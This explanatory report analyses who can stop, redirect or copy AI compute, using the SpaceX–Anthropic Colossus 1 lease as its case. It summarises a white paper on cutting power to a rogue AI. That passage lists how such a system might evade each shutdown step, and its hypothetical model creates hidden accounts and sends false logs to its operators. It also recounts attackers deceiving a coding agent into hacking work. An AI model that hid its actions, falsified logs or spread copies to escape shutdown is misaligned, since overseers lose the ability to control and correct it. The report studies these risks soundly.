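# Veto power and commandeering power over AI compute: judging who can stop it, redirect it or copy what runs on it

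## What it means to stop, redirect or copy AI compute

AI compute is the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, together with the data centers, power and networks the chips need. In training, the chips process a large body of data repeatedly while a program adjusts a long list of numbers called the model weights. The trained weights are the model, so anyone with a usable copy of them and enough chips can run it, even if they had no part in making it.

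Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute gives governments an unusually good way to intervene in AI. Chips are physical objects, so access to them can be restricted. A few firms dominate the key steps in making them, and a large cluster needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to share, and one person's use of them doesn't limit another's. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive.

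### The parties behind one data center

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips but also use them for other things.

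Suppose, then, that a developer rents a site with 300 megawatts of computing equipment. By Epoch AI's conversion that is the draw of roughly 240,000 American homes. It is also about a sixth of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for its whole fleet at the end of 2025, so even a site this large would be only part of a leading developer's compute. The case is close to life: at a 340-megawatt site in Memphis, described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Behind such a site stand at least these parties:

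- The power supplier, usually a utility, delivers the electricity.
- The landlord owns the land and the building, and sometimes the chips inside it.
- The chip vendor sells the processors and often the software that makes them useful.
- The operator administers the machines day to day and decides which jobs run on them.
- The cloud platform is the system of accounts and software through which a customer rents and reaches the machines.
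- The network carrier connects the site to the outside world.
- The tenant, here the developer, brings the model and the work.
- Governments have legal authority over some or all of the others.

One company often fills several of these roles. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other firms, is both operator and cloud platform. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power, and its own software schedules jobs and monitors machines. It supplies developers but depends on Nvidia and others for processors, on the major carriers for network links, and on outside data center providers.

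Public records often don't show who holds which role. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and lists each project's operator separately from its owner, funders and hardware suppliers. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, even though the operator has the most influence over what the chips do.

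Several governments can have a claim on the same building. Besides the government of the country where it stands, these may include the governments of the country where the operator has its headquarters and of the users whose data the site holds. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

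### Veto power and commandeering power

Veto power is the ability to stop AI compute, or to withhold something it needs, without being able to decide what it is used for. Commandeering power is the ability to redirect AI compute to one's own purposes or to copy what runs on it. Commandeering takes three forms, which call for different kinds of access:

- Redirecting the hardware means running one's own work on the chips in place of the present user's.
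- Directing the running model means making the model already on the chips serve one's own purposes.
- Copying means taking a usable copy of the weights or data. It leaves the original in place, and nobody can undo it.

At the 300-megawatt site, these abilities belong to different people. The utility can open the breakers at the substation, and the chips stop once the batteries and any backup generators run down. It has no account on the cluster, so it cannot submit a job, and its engineers would learn little more from the power line than how hard the machines were working. When the power returns, the same tenant resumes using the same chips.

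The landlord can do more, at least if it owns the chips as well as the building. When the lease ends, it gets back working machines, which it can use to train its own model or serve other customers. It does not get the developer's model. A tenant that leaves in good order deletes its files and loads the weights somewhere else, and any sizeable developer will already have copies at other sites. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk, whose company leased the Memphis site to Anthropic, reserved the right to "reclaim the compute", meaning the machines. A landlord that owns only the building gets back a hall with a good power connection.

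The operator is the supplier closest to the model. It already decides which jobs run, so it needs no new access to redirect the hardware, but it would need further access to read the tenant's weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that compute providers hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell a large training run from a model that is answering users. Finer detail, such as what data went into the training, requires direct access to the customer's code and data. So an operator may control every machine in the building and still ordinarily know rather little about what its tenant does with them. How hard it would be to get further access depends on the technical arrangements at the site.

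Governments can exercise a veto without physical access to the data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order did not apply to the machines or give the department use of the models.

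Directing a running model, by contrast, may not require control of the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski also recount an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators, who had neither the chips nor the weights, told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing and delegated to it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations. This is a small and partial example, since they used a small fraction of the model's capacity through a service open to customers. Every paying customer directs a model in some sense, but this becomes commandeering when the developer would refuse the customer's purposes.

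### How the powers differ

The four abilities differ in how many parties hold them, whether anyone would notice their use, whether the holder can reverse it, and what the holder ends up with.

| Power | Who holds it at a rented site | Is its use visible? | Is it reversible? | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Many: utility, landlord, operator, carrier, governments, and the chip vendor for future supply | Yes, the work stops | Mostly; the lost time is gone | Denial only |
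| Redirecting the hardware | Few: the operator, the chips' owner once the tenant is out, whoever can compel them | Yes, if the tenant loses much capacity | Yes, the chips can go back | Computing capacity without the tenant's model |
| Directing the running model | Few: the developer, whoever has its credentials or can compel it; in small slices, a deceptive customer | Often not | Access can end; its effects may last | Use of the model while access lasts |
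| Copying | Very few: those who can read the weights in usable form | Often not, since nothing goes missing | No | A lasting model, given enough chips |

More parties can stop a cluster than can put it to use. Stopping it takes control of only one of the many things it needs, while using it takes control of all of them at once: power, working chips, a network, administrative access and, if the aim is to run the tenant's model, the weights. Each additional supplier is therefore another party that could stop the cluster, but usually not one that could take it over. Almost any complicated machine has a long list of parties that could stop it.

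Vetoes also work against redirection, because redirected hardware stays where it was and everyone who could stop it before can still do so. An operator that seized the chips for its own work would still need the utility, the carrier and the vendor's spare parts, and any of those three suppliers could shut the project down.

Copying is different because cutting power to a site does nothing to weights that have already left it. The copy can run wherever its new holder has chips, but a thief without a data center gains little from it. The ability to copy a model also gives nobody an advantage when anyone may download it. Moonshot, for example, scheduled Kimi K3's weights for public release.

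A table oversimplifies how visible each action is. A utility could pass off a deliberate power cut as a fault, and an operator could divert a few percent of the capacity without the tenant noticing. Still, a tenant whose whole site shuts down knows within seconds that something has happened, while a developer may never find out that its weights were copied.

### The closest earlier idea

Political scientists have studied similar powers in the networks that carry money and information between countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with physical or legal authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", and can limit or penalize its use by others, which they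 call the "chokepoint effect".

A state may be able to collect information from a network without being able to exclude other countries from it. By 2016 SWIFT, the cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States, acting with its allies, could oblige SWIFT both to hand over information and to cut off other states. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other countries. A state therefore needs laws and agencies that let it exploit its position in a network. Similarly, a party may be well placed to interfere with a data center but have no legal or technical means of doing so.

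*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, applies both effects to AI and relates them to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can turn its trading partners' dependence into political power. The chokepoint effect is a good description of an export ban on chips, or of the June 2026 directive. It is the concept closest to veto power, but a hub is a chokepoint because others find it very hard to go around. A utility has a veto over its one site even if the tenant can move its work elsewhere the same afternoon, and that veto becomes a chokepoint only as the alternatives run out.

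The panopticon effect fits more loosely. An operator's billing records and usage data are a modest example of it. Copying weights resembles it too, because the taker gains something while the original stays in place. But Farrell and Newman meant knowledge about an adversary's activities and intentions. Someone who copies weights gains a working capability, which they may be able to use against people who have no connection to the data center.

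Neither effect, watching or blocking, covers redirecting the hub to a new use, because the hubs that Farrell and Newman studied had hardly any other use. A government that seized SWIFT would still have a messaging system for banks. AI chips are far more flexible. CoreWeave describes its infrastructure as "fungible" between training models and running them, and an operator can give the same cluster to a different customer by loading different software. Someone who takes over an AI data center can therefore keep it working but run it for someone else.

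### Whether many stoppers amount to a check

Concern about concentrated power over AI usually starts from ownership. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. One reply is that none of the five is self-sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes this point about countries, noting that the United States leads in chip design and cloud computing but relies on Asian factories, which in turn rely on foreign equipment and customers. The paper calls this "asymmetric interdependence". On that view, anyone who might abuse AI compute needs the cooperation of someone who could refuse.

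The reply is about who can veto the use of AI compute, however, and the concern is largely about who can command it. The sociologist James Coleman separated these two powers in his work on voting bodies, where a member may have much power to prevent action and hardly any to initiate it. A long list of parties that could stop AI compute might show that power over AI is checked, if those parties could act in time and independently of one another and of the party they are meant to restrain. Otherwise, a handful of parties could still decide what the machines do.

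## List the parties and test what each can do alone

An analyst can tell who could only stop a cluster from who could put it to use by listing every party the cluster depends on and asking the same four questions about each. Colossus 1, the Memphis site that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, is a good example because both companies have had to describe the deal to investors, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described it publicly several times, though not always consistently.

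### Fix the body of compute

The list of parties should specify which chips it covers, at which address and on which date, because what each party can do alone changes with these details. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* is an amended version of the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Its glossary defines COLOSSUS as one data center on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, and COLOSSUS II as a group of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi.

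Anthropic's deal with SpaceX began at Colossus 1, on Paul R. Lowry Road, and later grew to include Colossus II. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' public statements. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June, SpaceX was describing a deal for about 325,000 chips across both sites. Colossus 1 alone, as it stood in early December 2026, is the better unit to judge, because SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Judging the sites together would show that SpaceX already runs its own work there, but nothing about the chips that Anthropic uses.

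### List everyone it depends on

The first parties to list are the suppliers of each physical input. SpaceX, for example, warned investors in its amended registration statement (*S-1/A#2*) that its AI business depends on power, water, AI processors, other critical components and telecommunications.

The list should also include the parties one step behind each input. SpaceX generates some of its power on its own side of the electricity meter, and has used gas turbines at Colossus 1. That weakens the utility's position, but adds whoever delivers the gas and an air-quality regulator to the list. Willison notes that the turbines first ran without Clean Air Act permits because the company had classified them as temporary.

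Lenders and lessors are easy to miss. SpaceWar, a military space news site, reported that SpaceX has a compute lease involving about $20.2 billion in payments to a firm run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. If any of that equipment is at Colossus 1, SpaceX doesn't own all the chips there, and the lessor needs its own entry in the list.

The last parties to consider are the people who control a company already on the list. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of its shareholder votes after the share sale, enough to choose the board and decide what SpaceX does without persuading any other shareholder. But he acts on the site through SpaceX, so he belongs in its row. A separate row would count the same power twice.

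### Ask the four questions

Of every party on the list, ask:

1. Can it stop the compute?
2. Can it run its own work on the chips?
3. Can it direct the running model?
4. Can it take a usable copy of the weights or data?

A party that can stop the compute and do nothing else holds a veto. The other three abilities are the three forms of commandeering.

The test should count only what a party could do without a new agreement from anyone else, because new agreements could give almost any party these powers. A utility, for example, could become a cloud company by hiring the operator's engineers, leasing the chips and licensing the model. Agreements already in force count because the other side has consented to them. A government's existing legal powers also count, because the recipient of a lawful order must obey it with or without consenting.

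Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, applies nearly the same rule from the side of the deployer, an organization that uses an AI model in its own business. Here the deployer does not own the model, as when a national payments operator rents one from a foreign vendor. Lim says the deployer has "sovereignty" over part of the system only if it can observe or act on that part without the vendor's continuing discretionary cooperation. A vendor's promise to help on request wouldn't be enough, because the vendor could change its mind.

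For each yes, record three things separately:

- **Technical ability:** could the party's own staff do it tonight, with the accounts, keys and switches they have?
- **Contractual right:** has the other side already agreed in a contract that the party may do it?
- **Legal authority:** does the law let the party do it, or make someone else do it, without that agreement?

A party often has only one or two of contractual right, technical ability and legal authority, and these change at different speeds. A contractual right can begin on a known date. A party can lose its technical ability when someone changes a password, and legal authority may last for decades without anyone using it.

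"Not public" is also a valid entry. A guess based on what such companies usually do would look as well supported as everything else in the table.

### The terms of the Colossus lease

SpaceX's contractual rights at Colossus 1 are harder to determine than its technical abilities, because SpaceX left the contracts out of its filing. When SEC staff asked about the omission in late May, SpaceX's lawyers replied that these were ordinary business agreements that the company didn't have to publish. Outsiders work from summaries and social media posts.

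The best-known term, a right to reclaim the compute, may not be in the contract. Shortly after the announcement, Musk claimed this right in a post, but only if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, pointed out that the press release did not include this condition and that it is unclear whether the contract does. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. SpaceX did not list the condition when it summarized the agreements for investors. The right is best recorded as one that Musk has claimed and nobody has confirmed.

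Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their computing agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage in SpaceX's share filing that Willison (2026) quoted on May 20, the day the filing first became public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) used the three-year total in its headline, but Anthropic would pay that much only if neither side ended the agreements early.

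About a week later Musk wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period, and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He promised Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp but said that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting the three-year figure, and took the 90 days to follow a 180-day base term.

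By June 3 SpaceX had amended its filing to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk was probably counting the shortest time the lease could last. The Next Web's reading implies a minimum of nine months, which doesn't fit SpaceX's text.

All of this is now out of date. Anthropic filed its own registration statement on October 26, and Cape Fear Advisors compared its terms with SpaceX's. After several amendments, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The monthly bill would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can give 90 days' written notice to cancel starting in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, so Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits in early April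 and at the end of May. Anthropic listed the dates by agreement rather than by building, so it isn't clear which of them apply to Colossus 1.

It is uncertain whether the lease will last much beyond those dates. In November, 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, reported word from a meeting between Anthropic executives and analysts that Anthropic would not extend the lease past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that he would happily take all the compute back. The report is second-hand, but it fits what Anthropic has told investors. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the company as saying that compute bought on short commitments costs significantly more than comparable multi-year capacity, and that it plans to replace the short commitments with multi-year capacity as its own sites open. Musk, however, claimed that Anthropic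 could seek another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported on November 23.

### The answers for Colossus 1

SpaceX is the hardest party to assess. It sells the capacity, with storage and networking included, under what it calls Cloud Services Agreements, which suggests that it operates the chips as well as owning them. If so, its staff could cut Anthropic off at any moment. SpaceX has no confirmed contractual right to do so in December 2026, and Anthropic would presumably have a claim for breach, but it would still lose the use of the chips.

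SpaceX could also put its own work on the machines. Its AI business, xAI, built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, and SpaceX told investors that the lease permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives" if needed. Its lawyers told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. They had reason to put this strongly, because easy redeployment was one of their two arguments that SpaceX did not depend on the contracts and so did not have to file them.

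*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives a less flattering account, based on Bloomberg's reporting, in which SpaceX ran into delays in passing data and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Both accounts could be true, because training one very large model across several buildings requires constant, fast data exchange between them, while a model that answers users can run well inside one building. So the answer is yes, though the site may suit some of SpaceX's work much better than the rest.

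There is far less evidence about the model itself. SpaceX stated that its customer keeps ownership of its content, AI models and data. This means the customer owns the weights, but it doesn't show whether a SpaceX administrator could read them while the machines are using them.

| Party | Stop the compute? | Run its own work on the chips? | Direct the running model? | Take a usable copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
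| SpaceX (owner and operator) | Technically, at once; by contract, on 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 | Yes, after removing Anthropic's jobs | No known right; technical means not public | No known right; technical means not public |
| Anthropic (tenant and developer) | Only its own work | Yes, while the lease lasts | Yes | Yes, the model is its own |
| Electric utility | In part; on-site power limits it | No | No | No |
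| Gas supplier | In part; grid power limits it | No | No | No |
| Water supplier | Possibly; reserves not public | No | No | No |
| Air-quality regulator | Legal authority over the turbines | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | Future chips, parts and support | None known | None known | None known |
| Network carriers | Traffic to users, if no other link remains; number of links not public | No | No | None known |
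| Lessor or lender | Claims on this site not public | Not public | None known | None known |
| US government | Yes, by orders to SpaceX or Anthropic | Only by compelling SpaceX, if a law allows it | Only by compelling Anthropic, if a law allows it | Only by compelling someone with access, if a law allows it |

Several cells in the first column are partial because stopping one input doesn't always stop the compute. For example, cutting the network links would stop Colossus 1 from serving Claude to users, but a training job with its data on site could continue. Whether a party can cause an interruption is a separate question from how long it would take to have an effect.

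The table also needs a date, because its contractual entries can change without any change to the machines. For example, SpaceX's entry would change if it gave notice in January.

### Three ways to get the table wrong

A party's job title can leave out some of what it can do. Roytburg's headline calls Musk Anthropic's "data landlord", which is accurate but incomplete. SpaceX also owns and runs the computers in the building, and it makes a model that competes with Anthropic's. Unlike an ordinary landlord, SpaceX has a use for the equipment its tenant uses, and has told Anthropic that it might want that equipment.

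SpaceX is a supplier as well as a competitor. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. According to Willison, SpaceX also sells capacity to Google. It has a competitor's motive to take the machines back and a supplier's motive to leave them where they are. Neither motive changes what SpaceX can do, so both belong in a note beside the table, not in its cells.

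SpaceX can decide whether Claude runs in Memphis, but it has no say over the copies that Anthropic runs elsewhere. Roytburg quotes Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, who said that whoever controls the data center "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". On the public evidence, that is much too strong a claim about what Claude does in Memphis. Moore also expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for losing the site.

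Counting a contractual right as a technical ability is a mistake. Anthropic has a right to use the chips until 2027, but if SpaceX turns them off, Anthropic can't keep them running and is left with a strong legal claim. Similarly, a lessor with title to some of the chips might be entitled to take them back, but it would probably need a court order and a way to physically remove them.

Roytburg's passage on Musk's post is headed "The kill-switch clause". SpaceX could already shut off the compute because it operates the site. Nobody outside SpaceX and Anthropic knows whether the clause exists. If it does, it might let SpaceX lawfully stop Anthropic's work without waiting for the notice period, but it would change only the contractual entry.

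People make the reverse error when they assume that a prohibition physically prevents something. Anthropic owns its weights, so it would be wrongful for SpaceX to copy them, but a security engineer would have to judge how difficult copying them would be. People can also mistake legal authority for actual control. A regulator had authority over the Memphis turbines from the start, but they still ran without permits.

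**Treating a party that can read data as one that can use the model.** Lim's audit is useful here because it splits access into four layers and asks about each one. For an organization that rents a model from a foreign vendor, the typical answers are:

| Layer | What full access would include | What the renting organization usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Control over what trains the model | Control of its own records; no view of the original training data |
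| Model | The weights, and the ability to retrain or repair the model | None |
| Infrastructure | Computers in its own country, under its own law, that it can observe | Partial; often a cloud region that a foreign company operates |
| Interaction | Complete logs of requests, answers and actions, and the ability to step in before an action takes effect | Partial; logs if the contract provides for them |

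Lim stresses that the layers are separable, so a contract or a change of product can improve access to one without changing the others. The payments operator might keep a perfect record of the model's inputs and outputs and own every transaction in it, but it still couldn't run the model if the vendor withdrew it. The businesses that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were in this position, since keeping their own data didn't keep the models available.

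The same separation applies to parties behind the site. Someone who can read Anthropic's traffic at Colossus 1 could learn a great deal about its customers, which would be a serious breach. But that access alone would not let them give the model instructions or run it elsewhere. Even a copy of the weights would be useless to them if it were encrypted and they lacked the key. The fourth question covers both weights and data, so it needs two answers when the answer for weights differs from the answer for data. A single "yes" would not distinguish a party that can only read the data from one that could run the model.

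## Measure how strong each power to halt is

SpaceX could switch off the machines at Colossus 1 tonight, but if Nvidia stopped shipping chips, Anthropic's work there would continue for months with hardly any change. An analyst who knows who holds a veto therefore still needs to find out how quickly it takes effect, how much of the compute it stops and how long the holder can keep it in place. The user's alternatives matter just as much, because a veto over one site does little harm to a user who can move its work by the next morning. It also matters whether the law lets the holder act, and whether the holder would want to.

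### A formula for the loss

Speed, completeness, duration and substitutes fit into a short formula:

**Loss = s × max(0, min(D, R) − H)**

- s is the site's share of all the compute the user has.
- D is how long the holder withdraws the input.
- R is the replacement time, meaning how long the user needs to find the input or the compute elsewhere.
- H is the holdout time, meaning how long the site keeps running without the input or after notice.

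D, R and H are all counted from when the holder withdraws the input, or from when it gives notice if it has to. The formula takes the smaller of D and R because an outage ends when the input comes back or the user finds a replacement, whichever happens first. It then subtracts H, the days when the site still runs. If the site can hold out for longer than the outage lasts, the result is negative and counts as zero. The loss is measured in days of the user's total compute, so a loss of 2 means the user lost as much computing as its whole fleet does in two days.

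The three examples below are illustrations with made-up numbers. In each, the site holds 20% of the user's compute.

| Illustration | D | R | H | Days without the site | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utility cuts the power | 30 days | 10 days | 2 days | 8 | 1.6 days |
| A landlord ends the lease on 90 days' notice | No return | 120 days | 90 days | 30 | 6 days |
| A chip vendor stops supplying | 30 days | Any | Years | 0 | Close to zero |

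The landlord does almost four times as much damage as the utility, even though it gives 90 days' notice (the same as at Colossus 1). In this example, the user needs longer than that to find another site of the same size. If the user had started looking 30 days before the notice arrived, it would have lost nothing.

Extending the power cut beyond the tenth day doesn't increase the loss, because by then the user has moved its work. The loss would still be 1.6 days even if the utility kept the breakers open for a year. Two more days of fuel on site would reduce the loss to 1.2 days.

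The loss from the vendor's veto is "close to zero" rather than zero because a few chips would break and nobody could replace them. If one chip in 200 failed during the month, at a steady rate, the site would be short of a quarter of one percent of its chips on average, or about 20 minutes of the user's total compute. The veto does more harm to a user that is growing. A developer that planned to double its compute in a year but received no new chips would end the year with half the compute it had planned.

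*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, the eight days offline would cost a 300-megawatt site around $160 million in revenue. The utility would lose only about $13 million from a whole month of missed sales to the site, assuming it charged $60 per megawatt-hour. Because a utility can do a lot of damage at little cost to itself, its own lost revenue isn't a strong reason to expect restraint.

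The formula doesn't account for the fact that replacement compute usually arrives in stages, or that some sites do work no other site can do. Those sites' share of the compute understates their importance. A cut can also be incomplete, as when a site loses its network links but its training jobs continue, so s should include only the chips whose work stops.

The formula leaves out legal authority and willingness because they determine whether the holder acts at all, but they can still change its inputs. For example, a holder that needs a court order usually has to ask for it in a way that the user will hear about, so the user can start looking for a replacement before its compute is cut off.

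### How long a site runs without the grid

Backup power makes the utility's veto weaker than it looks, as several incidents have shown in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. When a transmission line failed there in July 2024, data centers in Fairfax County all switched to their backup generators at once. Quartz (2026) reported that the grid operator, PJM Interconnection, and the local utility, Dominion, had to act quickly to prevent blackouts across the region. Its source was an incident report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* puts the size of the event at 1.5 gigawatts.

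A year later, a fire knocked out a substation in neighboring Loudoun County. The data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to the state's environmental agency, which Gottlieb cites. Generators can run as long as fuel trucks keep arriving, so a site's holdout time depends on its fuel contracts as well as its tanks. Holdout times vary a great deal. For example, an operator might reasonably decide that full backup for a training cluster isn't worth the price, since a training job can resume from its last saved state.

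A sudden loss of demand is also a problem for the grid. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) described how data centers dropped 3 gigawatts of demand from PJM's grid within seconds in 2026. Savalia expected mandatory rules that would make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances. A utility that deliberately disconnected several very large sites at once would risk the same kind of disruption, so it has a reason not to do so, or at least to do it slowly.

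Officials have also cut grid power to data centers, or asked them to give it up, without meaning to stop the computing. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Entergy, an electric utility in Mississippi, warned Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's data centers there off the grid at peak times (The Information, *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*). Cuts like these last for hours, so a site with two days of fuel loses nothing and the formula gives zero.

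Some sites now generate their own power for everyday use, mainly so they can start sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center and found that a one-year delay in the United States would cost about $550 million over the site's life, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. On these figures, it makes sense for a company to pay for its own turbines as a "bridge" until the grid connection is ready. The researchers caution that the model rests on many contestable assumptions and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure.

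The utility's veto depends on whether the turbines stay once the grid connection arrives. If the grid and the turbines can each power the whole site, neither the utility nor the gas supplier could stop it alone. A site that runs only on its own turbines is subject to the gas supplier's veto instead of the utility's.

Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk firm, tracks 12 projects that rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Axios also reported that the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went offline for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site ran on diesel. It reported that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing as part of its Stargate initiative with OpenAI. The refusal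 could contribute to a delay of several years.

The New Mexico official's veto is stronger than it would be over a finished site, because an unfinished site has no stored fuel or installed hardware to keep it running despite the veto. Officials who can do little about a running data center may therefore have a great deal of power over one that is still waiting for a pipeline. If the Carnegie figure scaled up in proportion, a rough assumption, each year of delay at 2.5 gigawatts would cost nearly $14 billion.

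### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether the US government could cut the electricity to stop an AI system that has escaped the control of the organization running it. The paper arranges the possible responses as a six-step ladder, with the power cut last because it is the most costly and least precise.

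| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
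| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses compute abroad |

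In a hypothetical case that shows how the earlier steps could fail, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data center. The adapted model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts to extract payments. The original developer can't shut the model down, because the license gave the developer no control over the adapted version or the hardware. Revoking the model's access doesn't work, because it has been creating new accounts for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong.

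Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, with a grid cutoff as a weak backstop. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explained that US electricity law has no procedure for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

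Backup power is one of five reasons the authors expected a shutdown order to fail. They cited two recent events in which data centers kept running on it after losing their grid connection. Another obstacle is finding the right building. Running a model takes much less compute than training one, so a rogue system could be at any of many smaller, less visible sites.

This legal analysis covers only the United States and a case that has never come up. It deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system, on the reasoning that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. Its finding also applies less well to a very large site, such as a 300-megawatt data center, because officials would already know where it is. They would still have to deal with its generators and the lack of a fast procedure.

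Stopping a dangerous system is also harder than causing a company losses. In the formula, two days of backup power reduce the user's loss only slightly. But the same backup that protects a tenant from a hostile utility would keep a runaway system running after the authorities cut its power, and two days could be all it needs to copy itself.

### An order that stopped a model in one evening

In June 2026, the US government stopped a leading AI model within hours, without interfering with its power supply. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

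At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

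CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) noted that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

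Customers who had bought access to Fable 5 through another company lost it too. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, all lost the model at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). These services have their own contracts and customers, but they could not replace one another as sources of Fable 5 because they all depended on the same developer.

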